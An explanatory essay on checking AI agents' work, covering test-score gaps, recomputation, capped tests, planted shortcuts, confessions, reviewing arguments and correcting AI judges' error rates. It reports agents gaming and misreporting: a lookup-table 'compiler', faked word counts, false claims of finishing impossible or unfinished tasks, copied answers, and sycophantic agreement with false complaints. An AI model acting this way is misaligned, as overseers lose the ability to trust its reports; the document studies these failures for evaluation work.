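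Trying more times to improve the work didn't reliably close the gap between visible and hidden test scores, and the largest gaps often grew. Codex's average gap was largest when it kept whichever version did best on the visible tests. The same strategy gave another agent, OpenCode, better hidden scores than one of the alternatives, so it isn't always harmful.

Zhao and colleagues go too far in treating the whole gap as cheating. One agent did write a 2,900-line "compiler" that looked up memorised test inputs instead of compiling anything. But an agent could also build each feature in good faith and fail to make them work together. Weaker models had larger gaps, as one would expect if some of the gap came from lack of ability. Both kinds of failure mislead someone relying on the visible tests, but keeping the tests out of the agent's reach can reduce only cheating.

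Changing what an agent can access while keeping the tests the same helps separate its coding ability from its access to known fixes. The code editor company Cursor ran models on coding benchmarks with both a standard and a stricter harness, the software that runs the agent and its tests. Claude Opus 4.8 at its highest setting passed 91.2% of the tests with the standard harness and 82.0% with the strict one. A lack of ability should lower both scores, so it explains little of the difference between them. Cursor describes its own model's standard score on one benchmark as a mixture of coding ability and access to known fixes.

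In these tests, newer and more capable models generally had larger gaps, although GPT models didn't show the same increase. Zhao and colleagues found the opposite, but their gap measures something different. A stronger model can be better both at making features work together and at finding published fixes. Cursor sells coding tools, so its figures need independent confirmation, but it reports that its own model, Composer 2.5, had the largest gap on one benchmark.

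### Recomputing the result

If a run's main result is a number, a reviewer can recompute it. They copy the submitted code into a clean environment, run it on the original data and score the output with their own version of the scoring script. If the result doesn't match the reported number, the agent may have invented the number, changed the scoring script or left out a step. The reviewer then runs the code on data the agent has never had. If the code reproduces the number on the original data but scores much worse on the new data, it was probably fitted to the original test.

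This would have exposed the imaginary agent that plotted made-up measurements, because its training code never ran. It would also expose the copied answers in the tests by Chen and colleagues, where the public score could be perfect while the private score was zero. But the reviewer has to pay for the computing again. For a long experiment, they can repeat only a few parts, as long as they choose them after the agent has submitted its work.

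Recomputing a result can't show that the experiment answered the right question, and it doesn't catch every cheat. When Huang and colleagues allowed agents to cheat on research tasks, 38 of the 505 confirmed cheats passed a rerun on unseen data. A similar number, 33, got past reviewers who saw only the code and reported score.

Hidden tests are also poor at showing why a run failed. Gabor and colleagues found that hidden tests added very little to an AI judge's ability to detect cheating on contest problems. An honest attempt with a bug fails them too, so a failure doesn't establish that the agent cheated. This hardly matters for measuring actual progress, because the program doesn't work in either case.

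### Tests that an honest agent can't ace

No honest solution should get full marks on a capped test, so some forms of cheating show up in the score alone. CapCode, a 2026 method for testing coding agents, combines a cap with randomised tests.

To see how a cap can work, suppose a program faces 100 tests, and 20 of them have two equally good answers. For each of these 20, the tester secretly picks one answer at random and counts the other as wrong. A flawless program will pass the other 80 tests and about half of the 20, for a score of around 90. It will score 97 or more about once in 800 attempts, and 100 about once in a million. An agent with a perfect score has almost certainly had access to the answers, even if its code shows no sign of cheating and its write-up describes a legitimate method.

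An agent can stay below the cap by copying only some of the answers, or because it has learned not to score suspiciously well, so a score of 90 doesn't prove honesty. A cap also doesn't expose honest failures or exaggerated descriptions, and it leaves part of the test no longer measuring ability. It could encourage cheating if the agent believes it needs full marks, as all-or-nothing scoring did with DeepSeek v4 Pro.

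Evaluators can also catch cheating without reading the agent's write-up by planting a shortcut and recording whether the agent takes it. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) describes a general method for building such shortcuts into tasks. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (2026) applies the idea to tasks on a computer's command line by leaving the solution or the hidden tests in a folder the agent can reach. The software detects when the agent opens them.

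Every detection in that benchmark corresponds to a real access, but an agent can cheat in other ways, so the measured rate is a minimum. A reviewer can tell from the records only that an agent opened a file, and still has to find out whether it used the contents. Someone has to prepare the task in advance, so planted shortcuts are more useful for learning how an agent tends to behave than for checking a finished project.

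### A separate channel for admitting failure

Some information about a run, such as whether the agent knew it had skipped a step, is hard to recover from the files. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes training a version of GPT-5 Thinking to report such information in a *confession*, a second output after the main answer. A confession is still the agent's account, but the training rewards it differently from the main answer.

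After answering, the model receives a system message with instructions to write a three-part report. It lists the instructions and constraints it should have followed, assesses whether it met each one, and describes any uncertainties or difficult judgements. A separate reward model scores the report for honesty alone. This score doesn't affect the reward for the main answer, and admitting to a violation raises the report's reward.

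In one example, a user asked for a letter from a chef trying a new sport, with sentences alternating between 12 and 18 words. The model put a word count after each sentence to look as though it had complied. The first sentence was marked "(12)" but had 11 words. In its confession, the model reported that it had not met the requirement.

On tests designed to provoke bad behaviour, the model broke its instructions without confessing 4.4% of the time on average. As OpenAI defines it, this figure appears to be a share of all answers, including those in which the model complied. A reviewer needs the share of violations that go unreported, which also depends on how often the model broke its instructions. If it had done so in 20% of answers, it would have failed to confess to 22% of its violations, and if it had done so in half, about 9%.

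OpenAI also tested what happens when the grader is easy to fool, by training the model with rewards from a weaker model that graded both the answers and the confessions. The weak grader's scores for the answers rose, but a stronger grader's scores fell. The confessions became more accurate, and eventually the model admitted nearly all of its violations. OpenAI's explanation is that telling the truth and pointing to evidence is usually easier than inventing a consistent false story.

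If that is right, confessions could work where nobody knows the correct answer, since the training doesn't require labels showing which answers broke the rules. But OpenAI calls the work a proof of concept and used relatively little data and computing power. Most of the missed violations occurred when the instructions were ambiguous or the model hadn't realised that it had made a mistake. Confessions can't reveal flaws the agent hasn't noticed, which may be the most common kind in difficult research.

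Separating the answer from the confession may also be necessary. *A Concurrent Structured Record Mirrored the Prose It Accompanied* (2026) tested a version that replaced special training with a prompt to fill in a structured record as part of the same answer. In a scenario about hiding an unfinished tool call, the record matched the prose. Adding a "problems encountered" box to a report therefore may not give a reviewer a second source of information.

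The easiest check is to ask the agent whether it completed all the instructions. Greenblatt's agents usually admitted it when they hadn't, although some models in other experiments kept up a false claim. The wording of the question also matters. In the spam-classifier test, the user complained about copied messages even when there were none. GPT-5 and Sonnet 5 hadn't copied any in their 40 runs, but they never disputed the complaint. Sonnet 5 tended to agree and criticise the examples that were too close to the test messages, while GPT-5 usually just replaced them.

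An agent's agreement with an accusation is weak evidence that the accusation is true. A neutral request for evidence is more useful. For example, the reviewer can ask the agent to go through the instructions and name the file or log that shows it completed each one, and then open those files.

### An argument with no test

These checks become harder to use when the work is an argument. Suppose an agent writes 40 pages arguing that a test for dishonesty that works on today's language models will also work on much more capable ones. The more capable models don't exist yet, there is no script to run, and experts disagree about several of the premises.

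*Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) calls this kind of work a "hard-to-supervise fuzzy task", meaning that it has no clear criteria for success and that human judgement of it is systematically flawed. The paper distinguishes it from tasks that are only hard to define. For example, nobody can write exact rules for recognising a bus in a photograph, but people reliably agree on whether there is one.

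Adding reviewers doesn't correct a systematic error. Physicists in the 19th century widely accepted that light travelled through a substance called the aether, and a larger panel of them would have reached the same conclusion.

Bowkis and colleagues at AISI expect such errors to be harder to catch in AI research than in human research. Training on human approval removes only the mistakes that reviewers notice. Agents also make mistakes that people aren't used to looking for. For example, an agent might name a file "scheming_test.py" and so reveal to the model under test that it is being tested. Agents can also produce so much work that reviewers have to hurry. The researchers argue that these problems are likely, but they don't measure how often they occur.

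Of the checks described so far, independent review is the easiest to apply to the 40-page case, but the reviewer can't examine the work before reading the write-up, because they are the same document. It still helps to give the reviewer a list of things to check, such as whether the agent changed the meaning of "dishonesty" halfway through, replaced the question with an easier one, or cited a paper that doesn't support the claim. These checks don't establish whether the main premise is true.

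One expert can rate the argument quickly while another spends a week on it before rating it. If the second rating is much lower, that would suggest the argument looks better than it is. But if both experts share a mistaken assumption, their ratings will match and both will be wrong. A confession from the agent could reveal doubts it left out, but not an error it failed to notice.

The nearest equivalent of a capped test is a question on which honest success is impossible. A reviewer could ask the agent to prove a statement already known to be false, and see whether it reports failure or submits a convincing proof. Developers run similar tests with code. Bowkis and colleagues cite developers' own reports that Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on impossible coding tasks 45% of the time by default and that GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have completed such a task in 29% of samples. A reviewer can learn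 from such a test how the agent behaves when it can't succeed, but not whether the 40-page argument is sound.

#### Planting errors

One can also test the reviewers by planting errors for them to find. Bowkis and colleagues propose a contest in which one team has an agent hide errors in a collection of research papers, and a second team tries to find them with help from other agents. Because the first team knows where the errors are, it can record which kinds the second team misses and compare different ways of reviewing.

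If reviewers find 28 of 40 planted errors, they have caught 70%, though with so few errors the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 55% to 82%. If they also find 14 genuine errors, a 70% rate would mean there were 20 in total and six remain, assuming genuine errors are as easy to find as planted ones. Genuine errors may well be harder to find, since training tends to leave the mistakes that people miss, so the real number could be much higher. Whoever runs the contest must also remove the planted errors afterwards, or they could end up in later work.

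#### Splitting up the argument

A reviewer could instead divide the 40 pages into smaller claims and check each one. Some would be easy to check, such as whether a cited experiment found what the agent says it found. Others would still need judgement, such as how well results from a small model deliberately made dishonest apply to a large model that became dishonest by itself. Splitting helps if each piece is easier to judge than the whole, but Bowkis and colleagues consider it an open question how often this is true for such research.

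A reviewer is also more likely to make a mistake when there are more claims to judge. If the argument depends on 12 claims and a reviewer judges each one correctly 95% of the time, the chance of judging all 12 correctly is 54%, assuming the mistakes are independent.

Recombining the pieces is even harder when they support the conclusion without proving it. Suppose ten papers each report a result that is twice as likely if the conclusion is true as if it is false. Starting from even odds, ten independent results would make the conclusion about 99.9% likely. But if all ten rely on one shared assumption and would be right or wrong together, they count as one result, and the conclusion is only about 67% likely. A reviewer could check every paper correctly and still be badly overconfident. According to Bowkis and colleagues, existing methods for splitting up difficult work don't have a good way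 to handle this because they assume the pieces are simple to recombine.

#### Replication and debate

In independent replication, a second researcher answers the same question without seeing the first answer. If they reach the same conclusion by a different method, that conclusion is more credible. If the answers disagree, the reviewer can examine the points where they differ. The drawback is that this at least doubles the work.

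Using a second agent is cheaper but less informative. Two copies of a model share training and are likely to make the same mistakes, and even different models may have learned from similar data. Agreement between agents should therefore count for less than agreement between people with different methods and starting assumptions, though those people can also share biases, as the physicists who believed in the aether did.

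In a structured debate, two agents argue for opposite answers while a person judges. Each agent has a reason to expose the weakest step in the other's argument, so the judge may be able to decide by checking one crucial claim instead of all 40 pages. Debate works best on deductive arguments, where one false step is enough to make the argument fail. In the dishonesty example, the debate is more likely to end with a question such as how relevant one experiment is, which the judge may get wrong for the same reasons as before. Both debaters could also accept a false premise, and then neither would challenge it.

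#### Waiting for the outcome

Sometimes the only convincing check is what happens later. Experiments such as Michelson and Morley's in 1887, followed by Einstein's theory of relativity in 1905, eventually forced physicists to give up the aether. Science often corrects poor judgement this way, but faster in fields where ideas are easy to test than in fields such as psychology.

A research group can use this approach by recording its reviewers' ratings now and comparing them with what it knows in a year. It also has to track the rejected projects, or it will never discover which good ones its reviewers turned down. Even then, a project may succeed or fail for reasons unrelated to the quality of the original argument.

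Waiting isn't acceptable when being wrong would cause serious harm. If the 40-page case persuades a company to release a dishonest model, the company may discover the error only after the model has done damage. Bowkis and colleagues therefore think AI safety research can't depend on trial and error to correct reviewers' mistakes.

#### Practising on problems with known answers

Bowkis and colleagues see two main ways to get reliable work on such tasks. One is to train agents on related tasks that people can judge and hope that the ability carries over. For example, an agent might learn to predict the results of existing honesty tests and then design a new one. But people would need to be able to judge the new test to confirm that the ability had carried over. The other way is to improve the judging, with debate, splitting or similar methods. They also mention simpler measures, such as selecting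 and training reviewers, making agents point out their important decisions, and having experts revise their opinions over several structured rounds, but doubt that these will be enough.

They suggest trying the methods on problems with known answers to find out which ones work. In one version, non-experts review work that an expert can judge easily, and comparing their judgments with the expert's shows how much each method helps. In another, agents take over a finished research project from its notes, code and meeting records, and researchers compare the agents' work with the original team's. The project must be too recent for its results to have been in the agents' training data. Kirgis and colleagues' test with two unpublished papers was a small example of the same idea.

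They also propose testing whether agents can make predictions about groups of related events, which would show how well they combine evidence that isn't independent. Another proposal is to have an agent replace a large body of research with a few new studies that people have time to read. A second agent would then try to predict the conclusions of the original research from the new studies alone, and its accuracy would show how much of the original information the new studies had kept.

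None of these proposals has results yet. Someone has also already solved the practice problems, so a review method could do well on all of them and still fail on a question that no expert has been able to answer.

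## Measuring the reviewer's own error

A *labelled audit* measures reviewers' mistakes on real work, whereas planted errors and practice problems show how they perform on prepared work. Someone takes a sample of runs that the reviewer has already rated and independently establishes each run's reference outcome. If the sample is good, a developer can use it to estimate how many of the unaudited runs succeeded, even if the reviewer makes many mistakes.

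### Correcting the accepted share

Suppose a reviewer accepts or rejects each run. Let *p* be the true success rate, *T* the true acceptance rate and *F* the false acceptance rate. The reviewer accepts a share *T* of the successes and a share *F* of the failures, so the share of all runs that it accepts is

*q* = *T* × *p* + *F* × (1 − *p*) = *F* + *J* × *p*

where *J* = *T* − *F* is the difference between the two acceptance rates. Solving for the success rate gives

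*p* = (*q* − *F*) ÷ *J*

This is the Rogan–Gladen correction, which Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to AI judges.

A reviewer with *F* = 0.2 and *T* = 0.9 has *J* = 0.7. If half of an agent's runs succeed, the reviewer accepts 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.5 = 55% of all runs. Subtracting 0.2 from 0.55 and dividing by 0.7 gives the true success rate, 50%.

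For the same reviewer, the uncorrected share is too high for agents that succeed less than two thirds of the time and too low for agents that succeed more often. The reviewer would accept 27% of the runs of an agent that succeeds 10% of the time, and 83% of the runs of an agent that succeeds 90% of the time. The two agents' success rates differ by 80 percentage points, but their accepted shares differ by only 56, because the reviewer's errors multiply any difference in success rates by *J*.

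The developer has to estimate *F* and *T* from the audit, which may contain few failures. If 90% of runs succeed, a random audit of 100 runs will contain only about ten failures. If the reviewer accepted six of those ten, the true value of *F* could plausibly be from about 31% to 83%. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) reports an extreme case from a test of whether the items that language models recommend exist in a catalogue. Only three of the labelled items were missing from the film catalogue, so one of the judge's error rates was estimated from only three cases. Three of the four corrected rates came out below zero.

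A developer who has labelled 100 runs could ignore the reviewer and estimate the success rate from how many of the 100 succeeded. In the example above, this estimate would typically be off by 5 points. Using 50 labelled successes and 50 labelled failures to correct the reviewer's verdicts would do no better, even if the reviewer rated an unlimited number of runs. Lee and colleagues worked out how accurate a judge must be for the correction to beat labels alone. None of the seven judges they tested was accurate enough on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two chatbot answers, though GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on an easier set of questions.

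The correction therefore saves the most work if the developer can measure *F* and *T* once and reuse them. Lee and colleagues show that reusing them is valid even when the new runs have a different success rate from the audited ones, provided the reviewer still accepts the same share of successes and the same share of failures.

### Reusing old error rates on a new agent

That condition fails if a new agent's failures are more convincing. Suppose the new agent also succeeds half the time and the reviewer still accepts 90% of its successes, but accepts 35% of its failures instead of 20%.

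| | Old agent | New agent | Apparent gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| True success rate | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| Share that the reviewer accepts | 55% | 62.5% | 7.5 points |
| Corrected with the old agent's error rates | 50% | 60.7% | 10.7 points |
| Corrected with each agent's own error rates | 50% | 50% | 0 |

The raw comparison shows an improvement that never happened, and the correction makes it look bigger. To see why, let *d* be the extra share of runs that the reviewer accepts only because its error rates have changed:

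*d* = (rise in *F*) × (1 − *p*) + (rise in *T*) × *p*

Here *p* is the new agent's success rate, so *d* is 0.15 × 0.5 = 0.075. With the old values of *F* and *J*, the new agent's accepted share is *q* = *F* + *J* × *p* + *d*. Subtracting *F* and dividing by *J* then gives

(*q* − *F*) ÷ *J* = *p* + *d* ÷ *J*

The correction also divides the error by *J*, so an error of 7.5 percentage points becomes about 10.7 points when *J* is 0.7. With a poor reviewer whose *J* is 0.2, the same error would become 37.5 points.

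The old error rates can still help if the new agent is much better than the old one. If the new agent succeeded 80% of the time, the estimated gain would be 24 points from the accepted shares and about 34 from the corrected figures, which is closer to the true gain of 30. The correction removes the shrinkage but also magnifies *d*. When two agents are nearly equal, as successive versions of an agent often are, there is hardly any shrinkage to remove, so the correction mostly magnifies *d*.

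Li tested this on 20 pairs of successive coding agents, with three judges for each pair. The judges' raw comparisons differed from the test results by an average of 3.8 percentage points. When Li corrected the new version's score with the old version's error rates, the average error rose to 19.5 points, and 59 of the 60 comparisons became less accurate. The judges' typical *J* on these pairs was only 0.19 to 0.38, so the correction multiplied any error by roughly three to five. In 35% of cases it produced a success rate below 0% or above 100%, which Li had to replace with 0% or 100%. On customer-service conversations, where one judge's *J* was as low as 0.11, the corrected comparisons were wrong by an average of 28 points for airline tasks and 46 for retail tasks.

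Some of this increase in error would have happened anyway, because dividing by *J* also magnifies the random error in a limited sample. Li simulated judges whose mistakes depended on the task but not on the agent, and the correction made their average error about 1.7 times as large. The actual increase was about fivefold, so most of it probably came from the judges treating the two versions differently. The increase also depended heavily on the judge. For Claude Opus 5.5, the correction raised the average error from 3.5 to 5.2 points, although it judged only part of the sample because of an outage.

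One of the pairs looks a lot like the invented example. According to the tests, an update to an agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.5 lowered its success rate by 0.4 points, which is no real change. GPT-5 mini's verdicts showed a gain of 8.0 points, and GPT-6 Sol's showed a gain of 9.6.

Reused error rates can also make a wrong ranking look more certain. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) compared two small language models, Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5, on biology exam questions. Gemma was 4.8 points more accurate, but the raw verdicts of two judges put it 12.7 and 11.5 points behind. Correcting both models' scores with one shared set of error rates widened the gaps to 33.0 and 21.8 points, with confidence intervals that excluded the true difference. Both judges were much worse at telling right answers from wrong ones for Gemma (*J* of 0.09 and 0.18) than for Qwen (0.38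 and 0.53).

Fiedler recommends estimating *J* separately for each model and being suspicious of shared error rates if the values differ. This check catches the problem in the biology case but misses it on mathematics questions. There, the two models were almost exactly equal and the differences in *J* were small enough to be chance, yet the shared correction still put Gemma 8.9 and 5.7 points behind, again with intervals that excluded zero. The check also requires labeling the new model's work, which reusing the error rates was supposed to avoid.

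A judge's mistakes depend on the work it is reading as well as on the judge and its prompt. Li's evidence suggests that judges are more likely to accept failures from better agents. So although Lee and colleagues reasonably expect the same judge with the same prompt to behave in the same way, I wouldn't rely on old error rates to compare agents.

 

### Auditing both agents on the same tasks

A *paired audit* avoids the problem by labelling current work from both agents. The auditor picks tasks at random, establishes the reference outcome for both agents on each task, and averages the differences, so the result doesn't depend on the reviewer. A hard task is hard for both agents, so its difficulty mostly cancels out.

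The reviewer's verdicts on the unaudited runs can still make the estimate more precise, through a method called *prediction-powered inference*. It is easiest to follow for a single agent:

estimate = success rate in the audit + *w* × (share accepted among all runs − share accepted in the audit)

Suppose the reviewer accepts 62.5% of several thousand runs. In a random audit of 100 of them, 48 succeeded and the reviewer had accepted 58. By chance, the audit contains slightly too few accepted runs. Since the reviewer accepts successes more often than failures, the audit probably contains slightly too few successes as well. With a weight *w* of 0.6, the estimated success rate rises from 48% to 48 + 0.6 × (62.5 − 58) = 50.7%.

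Errors in a random audit average out to zero, so with a fixed weight this adjustment adds no bias, however bad the reviewer is. The tuned method chooses *w* to make the estimate as precise as possible. For a useless reviewer, *w* falls to about zero and leaves the audit's own success rate, whereas the Rogan–Gladen correction would divide by a *J* close to zero. According to Fiedler, *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) also found the tuned method more precise than Rogan–Gladen for accept-or-reject verdicts. With the reviewer in this example, the confidence interval would be about 18% narrower than with the audit alone.

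To compare two agents, the auditor applies the same formula to the difference between them on each task. The reviewer's ratings help much less here. With 80 audited tasks, Li's 95% confidence intervals averaged 14.9 points wide using the tests alone and 14.2 points, about 5% narrower, when a judge's ratings were added. Fixing the weight at 1 instead of tuning it widened the intervals to 19.8 points.

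The saving is small because two versions of an agent succeed and fail on mostly the same tasks. Only the tasks where one succeeds and the other fails show which is better, and the reviewer has to recognise which version succeeded. In Li's data, the judged difference on a task typically correlated at only 0.21 with the true difference. The gain in precision depends on the square of that correlation, so a correlation of 0.21 adds very little. On a set of web-browsing runs, where the correlation was 0.46, the intervals became 13% narrower.

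Even a well-designed audit may be too small to settle a close comparison. Suppose two versions get different outcomes on a quarter of tasks, and one is 5 points better overall. Li calculates that an 80% chance of detecting this difference on future tasks would require auditing about 778 tasks without a judge, or 613 with a judge as informative as in the web-browsing runs, but SWE-bench Verified has only 500 tasks. Li also suggests auditing at least 40 tasks, because intervals based on 20 contained the right answer slightly less than 90% of the time, rather than the intended 95%. Using the judges alone was worse, with intervals that contained the right answer in only 80% of comparisons.

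### Using the labels to improve the reviewer

Labelled runs can also help to write better instructions for a reviewer. *Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation* (Quinn, Dylan and colleagues, 2026) describes a method for this called RubricForge. A language model starts with a general rubric, or list of criteria, and uses it to judge a few labelled runs. It is then told which verdicts were wrong and rewrites the rubric to describe the signs it missed. The software keeps a new rubric if the verdicts it produces on a separate set of runs match the reference outcomes at least as well as those from earlier rubrics. The model doesn't change, so the result is a page of text that a person can read and edit.

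Quinn and colleagues tested the new rubric on 62 new customer-service runs from τ-bench, of which 52 had failed. The judge accepted nine of the failed runs with the general rubric (a false acceptance rate of 0.173) and six with the new one (0.115). This is a third fewer, although the abstract gives the reduction as "roughly half".

In all three runs that accounted for the difference, the agent had claimed a success that the record didn't support. One agent explained how much the customer would save by downgrading but never made the change. Another promised, without verifying the order, that a certificate was available immediately. The third reported a successful booking after the booking tool had returned a payment error. The new rubric required the judge to check whether the agent had verified the order and fulfilled the request, which a reviewer can do without trusting the agent's closing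 message.

Three runs are weak evidence, though. They were the only ones on which the two rubrics gave different verdicts, and if neither rubric were better, all three would still favor the same one a quarter of the time. On a set of online shopping tasks, false acceptances fell only from 23 to 22 out of 47.

The judge was also too strict to be useful. With either rubric, it accepted only two of the ten successful runs, so *J* was about 0.03 with the general rubric and 0.08 with the new one. A judge that rejected every run would have had no false acceptances and agreed with the reference outcomes on 84% of the runs, compared with 77% for the judge using the new rubric. Quinn and colleagues used a small model as both agent and judge, and don't know whether a stronger judge would benefit as much.

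Quinn and colleagues chose between rubrics by overall agreement, which favours strict rubrics when most runs fail. Choosing by Youden's *J* would give equal weight to accepting good work and rejecting bad work. Whatever the criterion, a developer needs fresh labels to measure the new rubric's error, because the rubric has already been fitted to the old ones. Quinn and colleagues got theirs by testing the rubric on tasks they hadn't used to write it.

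### Choosing which runs to audit

An audit should cover the current agent's work on the current tasks. Some developers periodically have the reviewer judge a fixed set of old labelled runs again. This is worth doing because an AI judge's provider may change the model without notice. But as Li points out, rechecking old runs can't reveal mistakes that the reviewer would make only on the new agent's work.

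A random sample is the simplest choice, but it contains few of the top-rated runs, which are the ones people use. The auditor can check more of these and then adjust the estimate for the oversampling. Suppose a reviewer accepts the 100 highest-rated of 1,000 runs. The auditor checks 40 of the accepted runs, chosen at random, and 40 of the 900 rejected runs, and finds that 24 of the accepted runs and 8 of the rejected runs succeeded.

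Pooling the audited runs would give a success rate of 32 out of 80, or 40%, which is far too high. Each audited run from the accepted group represents 2.5 runs, while each one from the rejected group represents 22.5. With those weights, about 60 accepted runs and 180 rejected runs succeeded, so the true rate is about 24%. The false acceptance rate needs the same weighting, which lowers it from 33% to about 5% because the rejected group contains so many failures.

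Yet 40% of the accepted runs are failures, and someone who plans to build on those runs needs this number most. A random audit of 80 runs would have included only about eight accepted runs. Oversampling them provides more, but makes the estimate of the overall success rate a bit less precise, with a typical error of about 6 points instead of 5. Oversampling doesn't always help with other questions. When Li oversampled tasks on which a judge had given two agents different verdicts, the comparison between the agents was slightly less precise than with a random sample.

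A small audit of the top-rated runs is often enough to discover that cheating is common among them. If 30% of those runs involved cheating and the auditor recognises every case, the chance that ten random audits find none is 0.7¹⁰, or about 3%. Rarer cheating is much easier to miss: at a 10% rate, ten audits would find none about a third of the time, and it would take 29 audits to bring that chance below 5%. If the auditor recognises only half of the cases, ten audits would miss a 30% rate about one time in five.

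If ten audits of top-rated runs find no cheating, the cheating rate among those runs could still be as high as about 26%.

Developers should report the false acceptance rate next to any correlation, because an inaccurate reviewer can still produce a high correlation. Li's three judges ranked the 35 coding agents in much the same order as the tests did (Kendall's tau of 0.71 to 0.79), even though they accepted many of the failed patches. Developers should also report the true acceptance rate, because a judge that rejects nearly everything will have a very low false acceptance rate. They should give all of these figures separately for each agent, with confidence intervals. If *J* is low, Fiedler advises making a weaker claim rather than looking for the correction that gives the most favourable answer.

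### When the labels are wrong

All of these methods assume the reference outcome is correct. Li's study took its issues from SWE-bench Verified, and OpenAI's 2026 audit of that benchmark found tests that reject correct solutions. Tests can also pass bad work. When Li asked GPT-5.5 about 175 patches that had passed the tests but that most of the judges had rejected, it agreed with the judges on 86. GPT-5.5 may be wrong about many of these, and the sample included only disputed patches. Experts sometimes disagree too. In the web-browsing runs, pairs of experts gave the same verdict on 89% of the runs that both had labelled.

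If the audit's labels are wrong, the corrected success rate will be wrong too. Suppose the reviewer with *F* = 0.2 and *T* = 0.9 is again rating the agent that succeeds half the time, but the tests used to label the runs reject a tenth of the correct solutions. The audit then labels some good runs as failures and, where the reviewer rightly accepted them, as it did most of the time, counts those acceptances as errors. The reviewer's false acceptance rate appears to be 26% instead of 20%, and the corrected success rate is 45%, the share of runs that pass the tests, instead of the true 50%.

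On hard-to-check tasks, underestimating the reviewer's error rate is more worrying than overestimating it, because the person who supplies the labels may be fooled by the same things as the reviewer. Suppose a reviewer accepts 40 out of 100 failed runs, and an expert auditor also mistakes 20 of those 40 for successes. The audit will then show 20 false acceptances among 80 failures, a rate of 25% when the true rate is 40%. Auditing more runs would narrow the confidence interval but wouldn't correct this bias.

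Some of this can be avoided if the auditor doesn't see the reviewer's rating before labelling, since it may influence the label. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* lists this among its weaknesses, because its labelling form showed the AI judge's verdict. It also helps to decide in advance what counts as success. GPT-6 Sol's preference for the weaker customer-service agent came from enforcing a rule that the reference outcome did not reflect, and more labels of the same kind would not have shown which standard the company wanted.

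For a research result or a long argument, the label may be only one expert's considered opinion. An audit can then estimate how often a careful expert would approve of the agent's work, but not how often the work is right. That estimate is still useful if the reviewer is much more generous than the expert.
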